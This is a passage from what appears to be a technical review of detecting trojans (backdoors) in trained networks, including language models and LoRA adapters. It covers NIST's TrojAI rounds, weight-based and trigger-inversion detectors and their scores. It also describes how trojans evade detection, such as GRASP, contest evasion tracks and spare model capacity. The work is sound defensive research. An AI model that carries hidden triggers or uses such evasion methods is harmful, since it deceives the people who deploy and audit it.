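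A detector can rank models better than chance, as measured by AUC, and still have a poor cross-entropy. In a 2024 round on network traffic, a detector that read the models' weights had an AUC of 0.72. Its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than answering 0.5 every time, because it assigned high probabilities to the wrong answers for some models.

Each score applies only to the population it was measured on. NIST warns on the leaderboard page that the results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

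### The populations

The test team built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The 25 detection rounds below account for 18,930 of the 19,264. Both totals include the holdout sets.

| Kind of model and task | Date | Training models | Test models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Jun 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Image classification | Aug 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 1,392 |
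| Image classification | Dec 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 1,584 |
| Image classification | Feb 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 1,583 |
| Image classification | Sep 2022 | 288 | 216 | 720 |
| Text: sentiment | Mar 2021 | 1,656 | 504 | 2,664 |
| Text: sentiment | Apr 2021 | 48 | 480 | 1,008 |
| Text: finding names | May 2021 | 192 | 384 | 960 |
| Text: question answering | Sep 2021 | 120 | 360 | 840 |
| Text: all three tasks | Jan 2022 | 210 | 420 | 1,050 |
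| Text: question answering | Aug 2023 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Object detection | Aug 2022 | 144 | 144 | 432 |
| Object detection | Feb 2023 | 121 | 185 | 486 |
| Game agents: LavaWorld | Jul 2023 | 238 | 238 | 714 |
| Game agents: randomised LavaWorld | Aug 2023 | 222 | 296 | 814 |
| Game agents: memory task | Sep 2024 | 48 | 48 | 144 |
| Simulated vehicle | Oct 2024 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| Security: PDF malware | Dec 2022 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
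| Security: Android malware | Nov 2023 | 120 | 120 | 360 |
| Security: network traffic | Feb 2024 | 48 | 48 | 144 |
| Security: network traffic | Mar 2024 | 384 | 48 | 480 |
| Security: malware packers | Aug 2024 | 120 | 462 | 1,044 |
| Security: Git | Dec 2024 | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Large language models | Apr 2024 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Large language models, instruction-following | Oct 2024 | 11 | 136 | 147 |

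Only some of these populations consist of siblings. The test team trained the early image classifiers from random starting weights. The object-detection rounds were among the first it built from public pre-trained models, and it made all the large language models by fine-tuning. According to the final report's chapter on one detector, the models in most rounds between January 2022 and August 2023 typically began as public pre-trained networks, so fine-tuned populations may have been more common than the test team's account suggests.

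Even rounds of fine-tuned models usually mixed several bases. The 2022 object-detection round used two architectures, so if the team split the 144 training models evenly between them, a detector had about 72 siblings per base, half of them clean.

The April 2024 round is closer to an auditor's situation. One competing team describes language models from this round that all came from a single Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The round also supplied only twelve training models to use as references, because the test team had cut the training sets over the years to encourage detectors that need little calibration. If half of the twelve were clean, about 15 million of the 7 billion weights would each separate the clean models from the trojaned ones by chance alone.

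### Reading the weights

One of the programme's teams, at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), first computed simple statistics for each layer, or each channel within a layer. These included the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness of the weights, and several measures of matrix size and structure. The team then used the statistics from the labelled models to train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest. This is a meta-classifier that takes its features from the weights instead of the outputs.

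One structural measure is the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix acts along its main directions. A matrix with three singular values, all equal to 2, has a stable rank of 12/4 = 3. If a trojan added a fourth direction with a singular value of 4, the stable rank would fall to 28/16 = 1.75, because one direction would dominate.

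These statistics don't depend on the order of a layer's neurons. An attacker can shuffle a network's neurons without changing what the network does, which would defeat a detector that looks for a trojan at a fixed position in the matrix.

A second team, at SRI International, divided the range of each layer's weights into 100 bins and counted the weights in each. It did the same for the layer's eigenvalues, then passed both histograms to a network that ignores the order of the layers. Ignoring the order was meant to help the detector work on architectures it had not seen.

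The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for both approaches. The last column gives the best score among the methods they classify as trigger inversion, which reconstruct the trigger instead of reading the weights.

| Round | Training models | Weight histograms | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three text tasks, Jan 2022 | 210 | 0.77 | – | 0.92 |
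| Object detection, Aug 2022 | 144 | 0.88 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, Sep 2022 | 288 | 0.68 | – | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, Dec 2022 | 120 | 0.67 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, Feb 2023 | 121 | – | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld, Jul 2023 | 238 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, Aug 2023 | 120 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Randomised LavaWorld, Aug 2023 | 222 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, Nov 2023 | 120 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
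| Network traffic, Feb 2024 | 48 | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, Apr 2024 | 12 | – | – | 1.00 |

The histogram detectors' AUCs range from 0.67 to 0.98. Sampling error doesn't explain that spread, because an AUC of 0.67 measured on 120 models, half of them trojaned, has a standard error of about 0.05.

Differences between populations explain part of the spread. The LavaWorld models were all small agents trained on one game, in which they had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. The trojan made them walk into it. The January 2022 round mixed three text tasks and nine architectures. The September 2022 image classifiers used three architectures and recognised between 10 and 120 kinds of street sign. Under the score model used earlier for siblings with different tasks, the variance between tasks is large in the January and September 2022 populations and almost zero in LavaWorld.

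The PDF round doesn't fit that explanation. Its models were all small malware classifiers with two to seven layers, yet the histogram detector scored only 0.67. The ICSI team's weight statistics scored 0.99 in the same round, so the weights contained evidence that the histograms lost. Feeding the raw weights into the SRI team's network raised its score to 0.80 but needed too much memory for larger models. The comparison with ICSI's statistics isn't strict, because Reese and colleagues present the histogram scores as leaderboard submissions and don't say which set of models the weight statistics were scored on. Still, a low score for one weight detector doesn't show that all weight detectors would fail on that population.

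SRI's own explanation is that treating layers as interchangeable may be too strong an assumption, and that histograms may discard too much.

### An outlier inside one network

A team at the University of California, San Diego, looked for an outlier among a network's own output categories, a method that relies much less on other models. In many image classifiers, the last layer has one row of weights per category, and its inputs are never negative. If a trigger sends every image to one category, almost any input must be able to produce a high score for that category. Positive weights therefore build up in its row, and the row's sum stands out from the others.

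The team tests this with Dixon's Q, a test for a single outlier in a small sample. Q is the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour, divided by the range of all the values. Suppose the row sums of a five-category classifier are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 14. Then Q is 10/12, or 0.83, which exceeds the 5% critical value of 0.71 for five numbers.

Row sums naturally vary more in some architectures and datasets than in others, so Reese and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a population of clean and trojaned models. Fitting a threshold on one number per model should take far fewer models than fitting a classifier with hundreds of features. Because the method compares row sums within the suspect model, part of the effect of that model's task should cancel out.

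However, the method covers only trojans that act on every category. Many TrojAI triggers affected only one source category, so training pushes the target category less toward accepting inputs from all the others. A classifier with two categories also has too few rows for this comparison.

### Why size and variety hurt

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when a reference set is available, and gets much worse on large, complex ones. The ICSI team found that detection accuracy fell as model size rose, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. One proposed reason is that a large network has spare capacity, so training can spread a trojan over many small changes, whereas in a small network it has to make a few large ones.

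The team lists other possible causes. A larger model yields more features, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting, and trojans may be easier to see in some architectures than in others. An auditor with many siblings could reduce the overfitting but could not make a faint trojan more visible.

The two object-detection rounds come closest to a comparison of uniform and varied populations. According to Reese and colleagues, the 2022 round used one dataset and two architectures, which favoured meta-classifiers, while the 2023 round used several datasets and architectures. The best trigger-inversion score fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. Weight methods did worse in the varied round, where ICSI's statistics scored 0.75 and an SRI detector based on the gradients of the weights scored 0.51. The SRI detector had scored 0.90 on street signs and 0.91 on PDFs.

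The models' spare capacity changed along with their variety. Majurski (2023), in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, told competitors that the models in the round had more spare capacity than those trained on a standard photograph collection. The SRI team blamed the diversity of triggers or a failure to find inputs that activated them. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that differences between tasks hide trojans in the weights, but they can't separate that effect from the effect of model capacity.

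### Searching for the trigger instead

Trigger inversion runs the suspect model and searches for an input change that makes it misbehave. For an image classifier, the detector starts from clean images, picks a target category, and adjusts a patch step by step until the model assigns the patched images to that category. Almost any network can be fooled by a large enough patch, but a planted trigger usually shows up as an abnormally small patch that works on nearly every image.

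This approach needs few or no other models, so differences between siblings matter less, and it held up better as the models grew. Its best scores in the four early image rounds ranged from 0.91 to 0.93. On small models, however, weight statistics did as well with much less effort. On Android malware, they scored 0.99, matching the best method in the other column, and processed all the models in the round in 12 minutes.

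Some entries in that column fit its name only loosely. For the LavaWorld agents, SRI measured how much small changes in what an agent sees alter its decisions, without reconstructing a trigger.

The main drawback is running time. Competitors in the 2022 object-detection round had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners took 50 hours on average because they ran a separate search for every combination of object, target category and position. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early. ICSI's weight detector took under an hour for a complete round, except on the large object detectors of 2023, which took 34 hours.

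A team from the security company Perspecta and Indiana University suggested using weight analysis as a quick first screen and then trigger inversion to check the models it flags. The second step matters because a weight detector produces only a score, while an auditor can test a recovered trigger.

The perfect scores on the April 2024 language models are surprising because Reese and colleagues also describe trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem. The Purdue team's winning method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of that output, appending it to ordinary prompts and checking whether the model continues with the same text almost regardless of the prompt, as a model trained to recite a fixed sentence does.

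TrojAI's first language models were trained to recite fixed text. Reese and colleagues report that this training also made the trigger easy to spot. Given "mercury", a model trained with the trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer" would always supply the other two words. The test team later built trojans without a fixed response. In one, the model answers the user's question correctly and then adds an advertisement for a made-up product, worded differently each time.

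The perfect AUC also rests on only twelve test models, too few to rule out a high false-positive rate.

### Moving between domains

The final report concludes that detectors transferred poorly between domains. The general idea behind a method often still applied, but adapting an image method to text took substantial new work. This is partly because pixels can change by small amounts while words can't, and because a classifier's outputs mean something different from the boxes an object detector draws.

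Detectors transferred better between closely related populations. SRI's detector for game agents reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on the randomised version without retuning. But the randomised version was the same game with the lava rearranged and a different trigger, so this result gives little evidence about transfer to more distant tasks.

Another SRI method, TABDet, addressed the mismatch in output categories that limited MNTD and universal litmus patterns. It runs a text model on inputs with candidate triggers and reduces the final outputs to a fixed number of quantiles, such as the minimum, median and maximum, so lists of 10 and of 43 outputs become features of the same length. A single classifier could then learn from sentiment, question-answering and name-finding models together. SRI reports that it beat detectors built for one task each, though this was the team's own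 comparison, not a sequestered one. The result suggests that a well-chosen feature can remove some of the differences between tasks without requiring more siblings.

### What more training models bought

TopoTrigger, an SRI detector for image classifiers, provides the programme's clearest figure on how the number of reference models affects accuracy. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of models used for training. The detector searches for several different patches that change a network's answer, favouring compact ones. It describes each patch by its shape, its colour and how strongly it changes the label, and passes these descriptions to a classifier trained on labelled models.

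If that means percentage points, doubling the population adds three points, and going from 100 models to 1,000 would raise a detector's accuracy from, say, 75% to 85%. The relation must flatten out because accuracy can't exceed 100%. It also comes from one detector and from rounds whose image models mostly started from random weights, so it applies to labelled models in general more than to siblings. A weight detector with thousands of features might gain more from extra models because it overfits more easily.

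Population size was only one of several influences on the round scores. ICSI's statistics scored 0.72 in the network traffic round, which had 48 training models. With about 120 training models, they scored 0.99 in two malware rounds, 0.95 on question answering and 0.75 on the 2023 object detectors. The kind of model therefore made a large difference even between rounds with about the same number of training models.

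### Overfitting to the training population

The test team also studied how much the submitted detectors had overfit to the models they were trained on. In one experiment, it ran detectors from round 4, the image round of February 2021, on that round's training, test and holdout models.

The Perspecta-led team, which then included Purdue and Rutgers, gave the clearest example. After a poor first attempt, its next three submissions did very well on the training models and badly on the test and holdout models. The submission after those did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and passed the programme's threshold for beating the round. Selecting by training score alone would have picked one of the previous three.

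None of the detectors that Reese and colleagues show did much better on the test set than on the holdout set. Teams can learn about a hidden test set from the score on each submission, but here that apparently did little harm. Similarly, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that several teams also met the success criteria on the holdout models.

The second experiment tested whether detectors worked outside their own round, and they often didn't. The test team ran submissions from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 (rounds 2 to 4) on the models from all three rounds. The Perspecta-led team's round 2 detectors did well on their own round, worked slightly on round 3 and failed on round 4. Another team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 and poorly on rounds 2 and 4.

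The models in all three rounds classified images. According to *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), the organisers built the round 3 models exactly like the round 2 models, except that they added adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs altered to fool it. This change alone weakened most of the detectors. The sibling models an auditor compares are likely to differ by more than this, since each uploader chooses their own training recipe.

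Reese and colleagues did see progress, as the Perspecta-led team's round 4 detectors also worked well on round 2 and fairly well on round 3. This may be because the team had by then seen all three populations and so had more varied models to train on, although it was also improving its methods over the same months.

The test team scored detectors in this study by cross-entropy, so some of the failures may be less serious than they look. A detector that still ranks another round's models correctly but gives every probability too high would score badly on cross-entropy and well on AUC. An auditor could fix that by setting a new threshold, if clean models from the new population were available.

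### What the organisers' choices left out

Sequestered tests reveal failures that a detector's designers might never see or publish, such as the score of 0.51 on object detectors and three consecutive submissions that had memorised their training set. They also evaluate different methods on the same models. But the released training models came from the same process as the hidden ones, so a meta-classifier could learn the organisers' trojans from labelled examples, which no real attacker would provide.

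The organisers also left some models out of the competition populations. They stored 28,235 of these from ten rounds, which either failed the accuracy criteria for release or were extras. Excluding inaccurate models made sense because detectors kept mistaking ordinary errors for trojans. The organisers had moved on early from round 2, partly because they worried about false positives, and the Purdue team found that the round's networks often contained natural triggers, ordinary features strong enough to change a network's output by themselves. A public repository also contains inaccurate models, so a screen would probably raise more false alarms there than on the leaderboard.

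Nearly all the trojans came from poisoned training data. The programme excluded trojans built into a network's architecture, because a buyer can find those by inspecting its structure.

In the Android round, the test team tried to make detection hard. It checked its planned trojans against existing detectors. The best of these had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 for one way of choosing the trigger. The competing teams still reached 0.99, using 120 labelled models from the same source.

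An attacker can also train against the detector directly. Some of the programme's researchers built such an attack, called GRASP, which makes the model's behaviour change less sharply around the trigger. They report that it defeats gradient-based trigger searches without weakening the trojan. The *Trojan Detection Challenge*, the separate contest whose networks had defeated MNTD, had an evasion track. Entrants received clean networks and instructions for an attack, and had to train trojaned networks that would be hard for a baseline detector to distinguish from clean ones. The organisers then trained that detector on the submitted networks and on clean ones they had held back, so an entrant's trojans had to evade a detector trained on labelled examples of them.

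## Linear classifiers on raw weights

The weight detectors described so far reduce each layer to a few statistics before classifying a model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a linear classifier on the weights themselves. The classifier could usually separate clean models from trojaned ones when the models were fine-tuned from a common base. The paper's tests on models trained from random weights give the clearest evidence of how much a shared base model helps.

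### Why the size of the weights is not enough

Huster and colleagues found that the average norm of a model's weights did no better than chance at separating trojaned from clean models among the TrojAI image classifiers of September 2022. They tested it because a trojaned model must react strongly to a small trigger, so it might be expected to have larger weights. The norm they used was the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a tensor (an array of weights, typically one or two per layer). The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped heavily. At the threshold where the false-positive rate equals the share of missed trojans, half the verdicts were wrong.

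They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the separate norms of all the tensors, and it classified 64% of held-out models correctly. So the norms contain some evidence that averaging destroys, perhaps because trojans enlarge some tensors and shrink others. On the same round, the classifier that used individual weights had an AUC of 0.99.

### From a list of weights to a verdict

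The method needs labelled clean and trojaned models with the same architecture, so that each position in one model's list of weights has a counterpart in every other model's. If a few tensors differ in size, as the last layers of classifiers with different categories do, the researchers leave them out. They join the remaining tensors of model $i$ end to end:

$$v_i = \mathrm{Flatten}(T_{i1},\dots,T_{iM}).$$

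Logistic regression turns this list into a probability that the model carries a trojan,

$$\hat{y}_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}v_i+b)}},$$

and finds the coefficients $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log\hat{y}_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\big]+\lambda R(w).$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. The sum is the cross-entropy that TrojAI used for scoring, and the penalty $R(w)$ limits overfitting by growing with the size of the coefficients. The penalty's strength was the only setting Huster and colleagues tuned for each classifier, and they chose it by holding out a random tenth of the training models 30 times.

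A network may have hundreds of millions of weights, too many to fit in practice, so the detector keeps only 1,000. It scores each weight $k$ by how well that weight alone ranks the labelled models:

$$\sigma_k = \big|\mathrm{AUC}_k - 0.5\big|.$$

A weight with an AUC of 0.1 counts as much as one with an AUC of 0.9. A linear score can only rise or only fall as a weight increases. If some trojans raise a weight and others lower it, the weight's AUC will be near 0.5 and the detector will drop it. The method therefore works only if the trojans in the population move some of the same weights in the same direction.

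Large tensors could crowd out small ones in this selection. A network might have a normalisation layer with 64 values and a token-embedding matrix with 20 million, and the 64 might be more informative. Huster and colleagues therefore first fit a classifier to each tensor alone, rank the tensors by their classifiers' performance on held-out training models, and pick the 1,000 weights from the 25 best tensors.

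Some of the selected weights will match the labels by luck. With 48 clean and 48 trojaned models and 10 million weights unrelated to the trojan, even the weakest of the best 1,000 would have an AUC of about 0.73 or 0.27. With twelve models of each kind, that AUC would be about 0.93 or 0.07, so a weight would have to separate the models almost perfectly to stand out from chance.

### What subtracting the base model does

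For models fine-tuned from one base, the detector can replace each tensor with its weight difference from the base, $T_{ij}-T_j^{\mathrm{ref}}$. This alone can't make clean and trojaned models easier to separate with a hyperplane, because

$$w^{\top}(v_i - v_{\mathrm{ref}})+b = w^{\top}v_i + \big(b - w^{\top}v_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Any hyperplane that separates the weight differences also separates the original weights once its intercept is adjusted, because the subtraction shifts every model by the same amount.

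Huster and colleagues found it useful in combination with normalisation, which divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its own values:

$$\mathrm{TensorNorm}(T_{ij}) = \frac{T_{ij}}{\mathrm{StdDev}(T_{ij})}.$$

The order of subtracting the base model and normalising matters because the divisor differs from model to model. Suppose the base model's weights in some tensor have a standard deviation of 0.1. Hard training changes a clean model's weights by 0.006 on average, and gentler training changes a trojaned model's by 0.002. At one weight the trojan triples the usual change, so that weight has changed by 0.006 in both models and its raw values are equal. Normalising the raw tensors divides both values by about 0.1 and leaves them nearly equal. Subtracting the base first means dividing by the size of each model's own changes, which gives about 1 for the clean model and 3 for the trojaned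 one. The classifier then in effect compares the pattern of each fine-tune's changes, regardless of their overall size.

That is probably why subtraction helped in three of TrojAI's fine-tuned rounds. It raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on the August 2022 object detectors, from 0.97 to 0.99 on the image classifiers, and from 0.90 to 0.97 on the August 2023 question-answering models.

### Sorting the weights of models with no common ancestor

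Subtraction also requires that a given position in the list mean the same thing in every model. This isn't true of networks trained from random weights, because training is equally likely to arrange the same hidden units in any order. But a fine-tuned model starts with its units in the base model's order, and fine-tuning usually changes them too little to swap their roles.

For unrelated models, Huster and colleagues flatten each tensor and sort its values. The tensors (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5, −0.2) both become (−0.2, 0.1, 0.5). Each position then holds a quantile, such as the smallest value or the median. Sorting keeps every value but loses its original location. They also tried sorting along different dimensions, using singular vectors, and aligning the networks' units before classification, but none reliably beat simple sorting.

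They tested the idea on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. According to *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organisers' account, few researchers had studied trojans built to be hard to detect. The contest had tracks for detecting trojans, evading detection, predicting the attacker's target label and reconstructing the trigger. Entrants improved greatly on strong baselines in detection and reverse-engineering, but at most 18 teams took part in the detection task, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a review of such contests.

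The contest had four image tasks with one architecture each, and all its networks started from random weights. Each task had 250 labelled training models, half of them trojaned. The labels of the contest's test models were not public, so Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out 10% of the training models and averaged the AUCs. Their figures are therefore not contest scores. The table compares them with results for the three architectures in TrojAI's September 2022 round.

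| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five-layer network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, MobileNet | Shared base | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, ResNet | Shared base | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, vision transformer | Shared base | 0.98 | 0.81 |

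Sorting made the failing detector work on three of the four contest tasks but made it worse on all three TrojAI architectures. The contests differ in their trojans and data, but each row compares the detector with and without sorting on the same kind of model, so those differences can't explain why sorting had opposite effects. Huster and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models represent concepts in a similar way, so sorting destroys useful information about where the changes happened. An auditor who compares siblings gets this information without extra work.

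Huster and colleagues say that sorting slightly degrades detection on fine-tuned models, but the size of the loss varies. On the TrojAI leaderboard, sorting left the AUC unchanged for object detectors (0.96) and image classifiers (0.99). The image classifier score can't come from the same test as the last three rows of the table, because AUCs of 0.80 and 0.81 within two of the three architectures would limit the overall AUC to about 0.95. On question answering, sorting cut the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. A sorted version that divided all of a model's weights by one standard deviation scored 0.95 there, perhaps because it preserved which layers had changed most.

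The unsorted method can also work on networks trained from random starts. It scored 1.00 on the CIFAR-100 networks and did as well as the sorted version on TrojAI's game agents, which also started from random weights. A trojan that shifts most of a tensor's values in one direction would show up at any position, which may explain these results.

### Results on the TrojAI rounds

Huster and colleagues submitted seven versions of the detector to TrojAI's hidden test sets, for every open round with at least 40 training models per architecture. Their main version subtracts the base model's weights where there is a base model, normalises each tensor, selects tensors and does not sort. The table gives AUCs.

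| Round | Training models | Architectures | Main version | Without subtraction | With sorting | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, Aug 2022 | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, Sep 2022 | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, Feb 2023 | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld, Jul 2023 | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
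| Question answering, Aug 2023 | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Randomised LavaWorld, Aug 2023 | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The main version matched or beat every competitor in three rounds, although the competitors had usually tailored their methods to each round. Subtraction made no difference for the LavaWorld agents, as expected for models without a common base. The researchers call the main version their most reliable on these rounds, so they may have picked it partly for its leaderboard scores, which would slightly inflate its results.

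The other versions test individual steps. Without tensor selection, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 on question answering and from 0.89 to 0.82 on randomised LavaWorld. Among the sorted versions that don't subtract the base model, dropping normalisation lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.93 on image classification and from 0.91 to 0.83 on question answering.

On randomised LavaWorld, the main version's cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than always answering 0.5. The ICSI team's weight statistics did better on that round, with an AUC of 0.95. These statistics include structural measures such as the stable rank, which can't be computed from a sorted list of weights.

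### How many models the method needs

Huster and colleagues conclude that the method generally needs a total of about 50 clean and trojaned training models to work well, although some architectures need only a few.

They also trained 400 small networks from scratch to classify clothing images from the Fashion MNIST dataset. They used two triggers, a checkerboard that changes few pixels and a watermark that changes many pixels slightly. Both had an attack success rate of 100% and left average clean accuracy unchanged. With sorting, 20 training models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both fully connected and convolutional networks, but performance was very poor without it.

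The researchers also used these networks to test the detector on unfamiliar trojans. They trained it on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested it on other clean models and models with the other trigger. The AUC ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 with sorting and from 0.45 to 0.63 without it. The sorted weights therefore contained something common to both trojans. But the training data, task and recipe stayed the same, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work on siblings that differ in those respects.

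### A round with three tasks

TrojAI's ninth round, a language round from January 2022, comes closest among these experiments to testing task diversity. It covered sentiment classification, named-entity recognition and question answering, and used three pre-trained language models (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA) for each task. NIST's web page for the round, *nlp-summary-jan2022*, lists 210 training, 420 test and 420 holdout models.

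Huster and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations of task and architecture, using about 23 models for each. Some of these classifiers still worked, but many did poorly. To test whether the populations were too small, the researchers added the test models, which the organisers had since released, to the training set, giving each classifier about 70 models. Every AUC on the holdout set was then at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77.

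Splitting the population by task keeps differences between tasks out of the comparison but leaves fewer models in each group. The result therefore shows the drawback of the split and doesn't measure how well one classifier would do across tasks. SRI's histogram detector, which doesn't have to match models weight by weight, also scored 0.77 in this round with only the original 210 training models, though on the test set.

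Population size doesn't fully explain the scores. Question answering was the hardest of the three tasks here even with the larger training set, yet the same method scored 0.97 on the August 2023 question-answering round with about 40 models per architecture. Something other than the mixture of tasks must have made the January 2022 models harder to screen, perhaps the kinds of trigger or how the organisers trained them.

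### Where the method fails

The clearest failure was the object-detection round of February 2023. All seven versions had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56, indistinguishable from guessing on 185 test models. The main version also made confident errors, with a cross-entropy of 1.14. Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in distribution and triggers between the training and test models. ICSI's weight statistics reached an AUC of 0.75 in the same round, so the weights still contained some evidence of trojans. Selecting individual weights is probably more fragile than using summary statistics, because a weight chosen for its behaviour in one population of models may behave differently in another.

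The second weakness is that the detector may work less well on models with spare capacity. On the question-answering models of January 2022, it did better on ELECTRA and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues take this as support for the idea that spare capacity helps hide a trojan. The evidence is thin, because with about 47 holdout models per classifier, an AUC near 0.77 has a standard error of about 0.07. Huster and colleagues suggest using models no larger than the task requires, but they did not test this defence. A developer who fine-tunes a large language model for a narrow job is using a larger model than the job requires.

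### Findings since 2024

Reese and colleagues regard the linear separability of clean and trojaned weights as a viable basis for detection. They analysed the programme's detectors, including nonlinear ones, and found that many coped well with changes of architecture and source dataset but were extremely sensitive to learning rate, number of training passes, model accuracy and trigger characteristics.

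Another follow-up tested detectors on trojans that work only some of the time. The test team ran all the teams' submissions up to March 2024 on models it had excluded from the August 2023 question-answering round because their trojans were too weak. The median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. For the April 2024 language models, four detectors with perfect scores performed much less consistently on twelve models with weaker trojans, and the worst fell to roughly chance.

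Linear classifiers and most TrojAI rounds deal with trojans planted by training on poisoned data. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies attackers who edit a small number of weights directly after training. Its scanner can work without a reference model. Among 22 models used in its development, the scanner labelled four of the five trojaned ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so that label does not help an auditor clear a model. It labelled no clean model "backdoored", but zero false positives among 17 models is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 16%, and the rate could be higher on models not used in development.

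*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also uses logistic regression, but on LoRA adapters, which contain far fewer weights than a full model. It replaces the 1,000 selected weights with 20 features per adapter and trains a separate detector for each family of base models.

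## Weight-only detectors for language-model adapters

A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, so an auditor can compare two adapters for the same base model matrix by matrix without first subtracting the base weights. Adapters also take little compute to train. Some researchers have made hundreds of clean and trojaned adapters for one base model, while TrojAI supplied only twelve training models when it first covered large language models. Most of these researchers report that their detectors separated the two kinds perfectly or almost perfectly.

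All of this evidence comes from adapters that researchers made for the experiments. It can show that a planted trojan leaves a trace in the weights when the conditions are known and uniform. It is much weaker evidence of how often a detector would flag an unusual but clean adapter, because the clean test adapters vary only as much as the researchers made them vary.

### PEFTGuard and its 13,300 adapters

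*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest collection, PADBench, which contains 5,900 clean and 7,400 trojaned adapters for nine base models. Its adapters are grouped by base model, dataset, adapter type and rank. Most groups have 250 clean and 250 trojaned adapters, but the groups for eight extra ranks have 50 of each.

The datasets include film reviews, news articles, questions about a passage, and two sets of general instructions in which the trigger makes the model produce toxic text. For film reviews and news, the researchers planted four kinds of trojan. InsertSent adds a fixed sentence to the text, RIPPLES adds a rare fragment such as "cf", Syntactic rewrites the text in a fixed grammatical pattern, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible.

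Every adapter in a group was trained on a random sample of the same dataset, and 5% of the trojaned adapters' examples were poisoned. Sun and colleagues describe no other difference between the clean and trojaned adapters. Task diversity within a group ($\tau^2$ in the score model) is therefore close to zero.

The PEFTGuard detector first multiplies each adapter's two small matrices to get the update $BA$. The shape of $BA$ doesn't depend on the adapter's rank, so one classifier can handle adapters of any rank. The detector uses the updates to the query and value projections, two of the four weight matrices in each attention layer, where the model passes information between tokens. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, that makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer condenses these numbers, and a small network then classifies the adapter as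 trojaned or clean.

In a group of 500 adapters, the researchers used 360 for training, 40 for validation and 100 for testing. Each adapter has about three million times as many numbers as there are training adapters, so a perfect fit to the training set would not show that a classifier works on new adapters. On the test adapters for Llama 2, accuracy was at least 98% for every dataset and trojan, with AUCs from 0.98 to 1.00. Separate classifiers for the other eight base models all had AUCs of 1.00. MNTD, the detector that queries a model and reads its outputs, scored 0.94 on film-review adapters but only 0.51 on instruction-following ones.

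PEFTGuard was still accurate when trained on fewer sibling adapters. On one of the instruction datasets, training on 100 adapters instead of 360 gave an accuracy of 97% and an AUC of 0.995. Training on 200 gave an accuracy of 100%.

It is less clear what the classifier recognises. One group of adapters uses AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that changes the rank during training, and their trojans worked on only 11% of triggered inputs on average. PEFTGuard still told these adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy, so it was probably detecting the effects of training on the poisoned examples, whether or not they produced a working trojan. Those examples taught the model toxic answers, and Sun and colleagues mention no clean adapters that learned toxic answers without a trigger. That control matters because Petrowitsch and colleagues' clean twins looked like the trojaned model after learning refusals.

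### Where PEFTGuard transfers and where it fails

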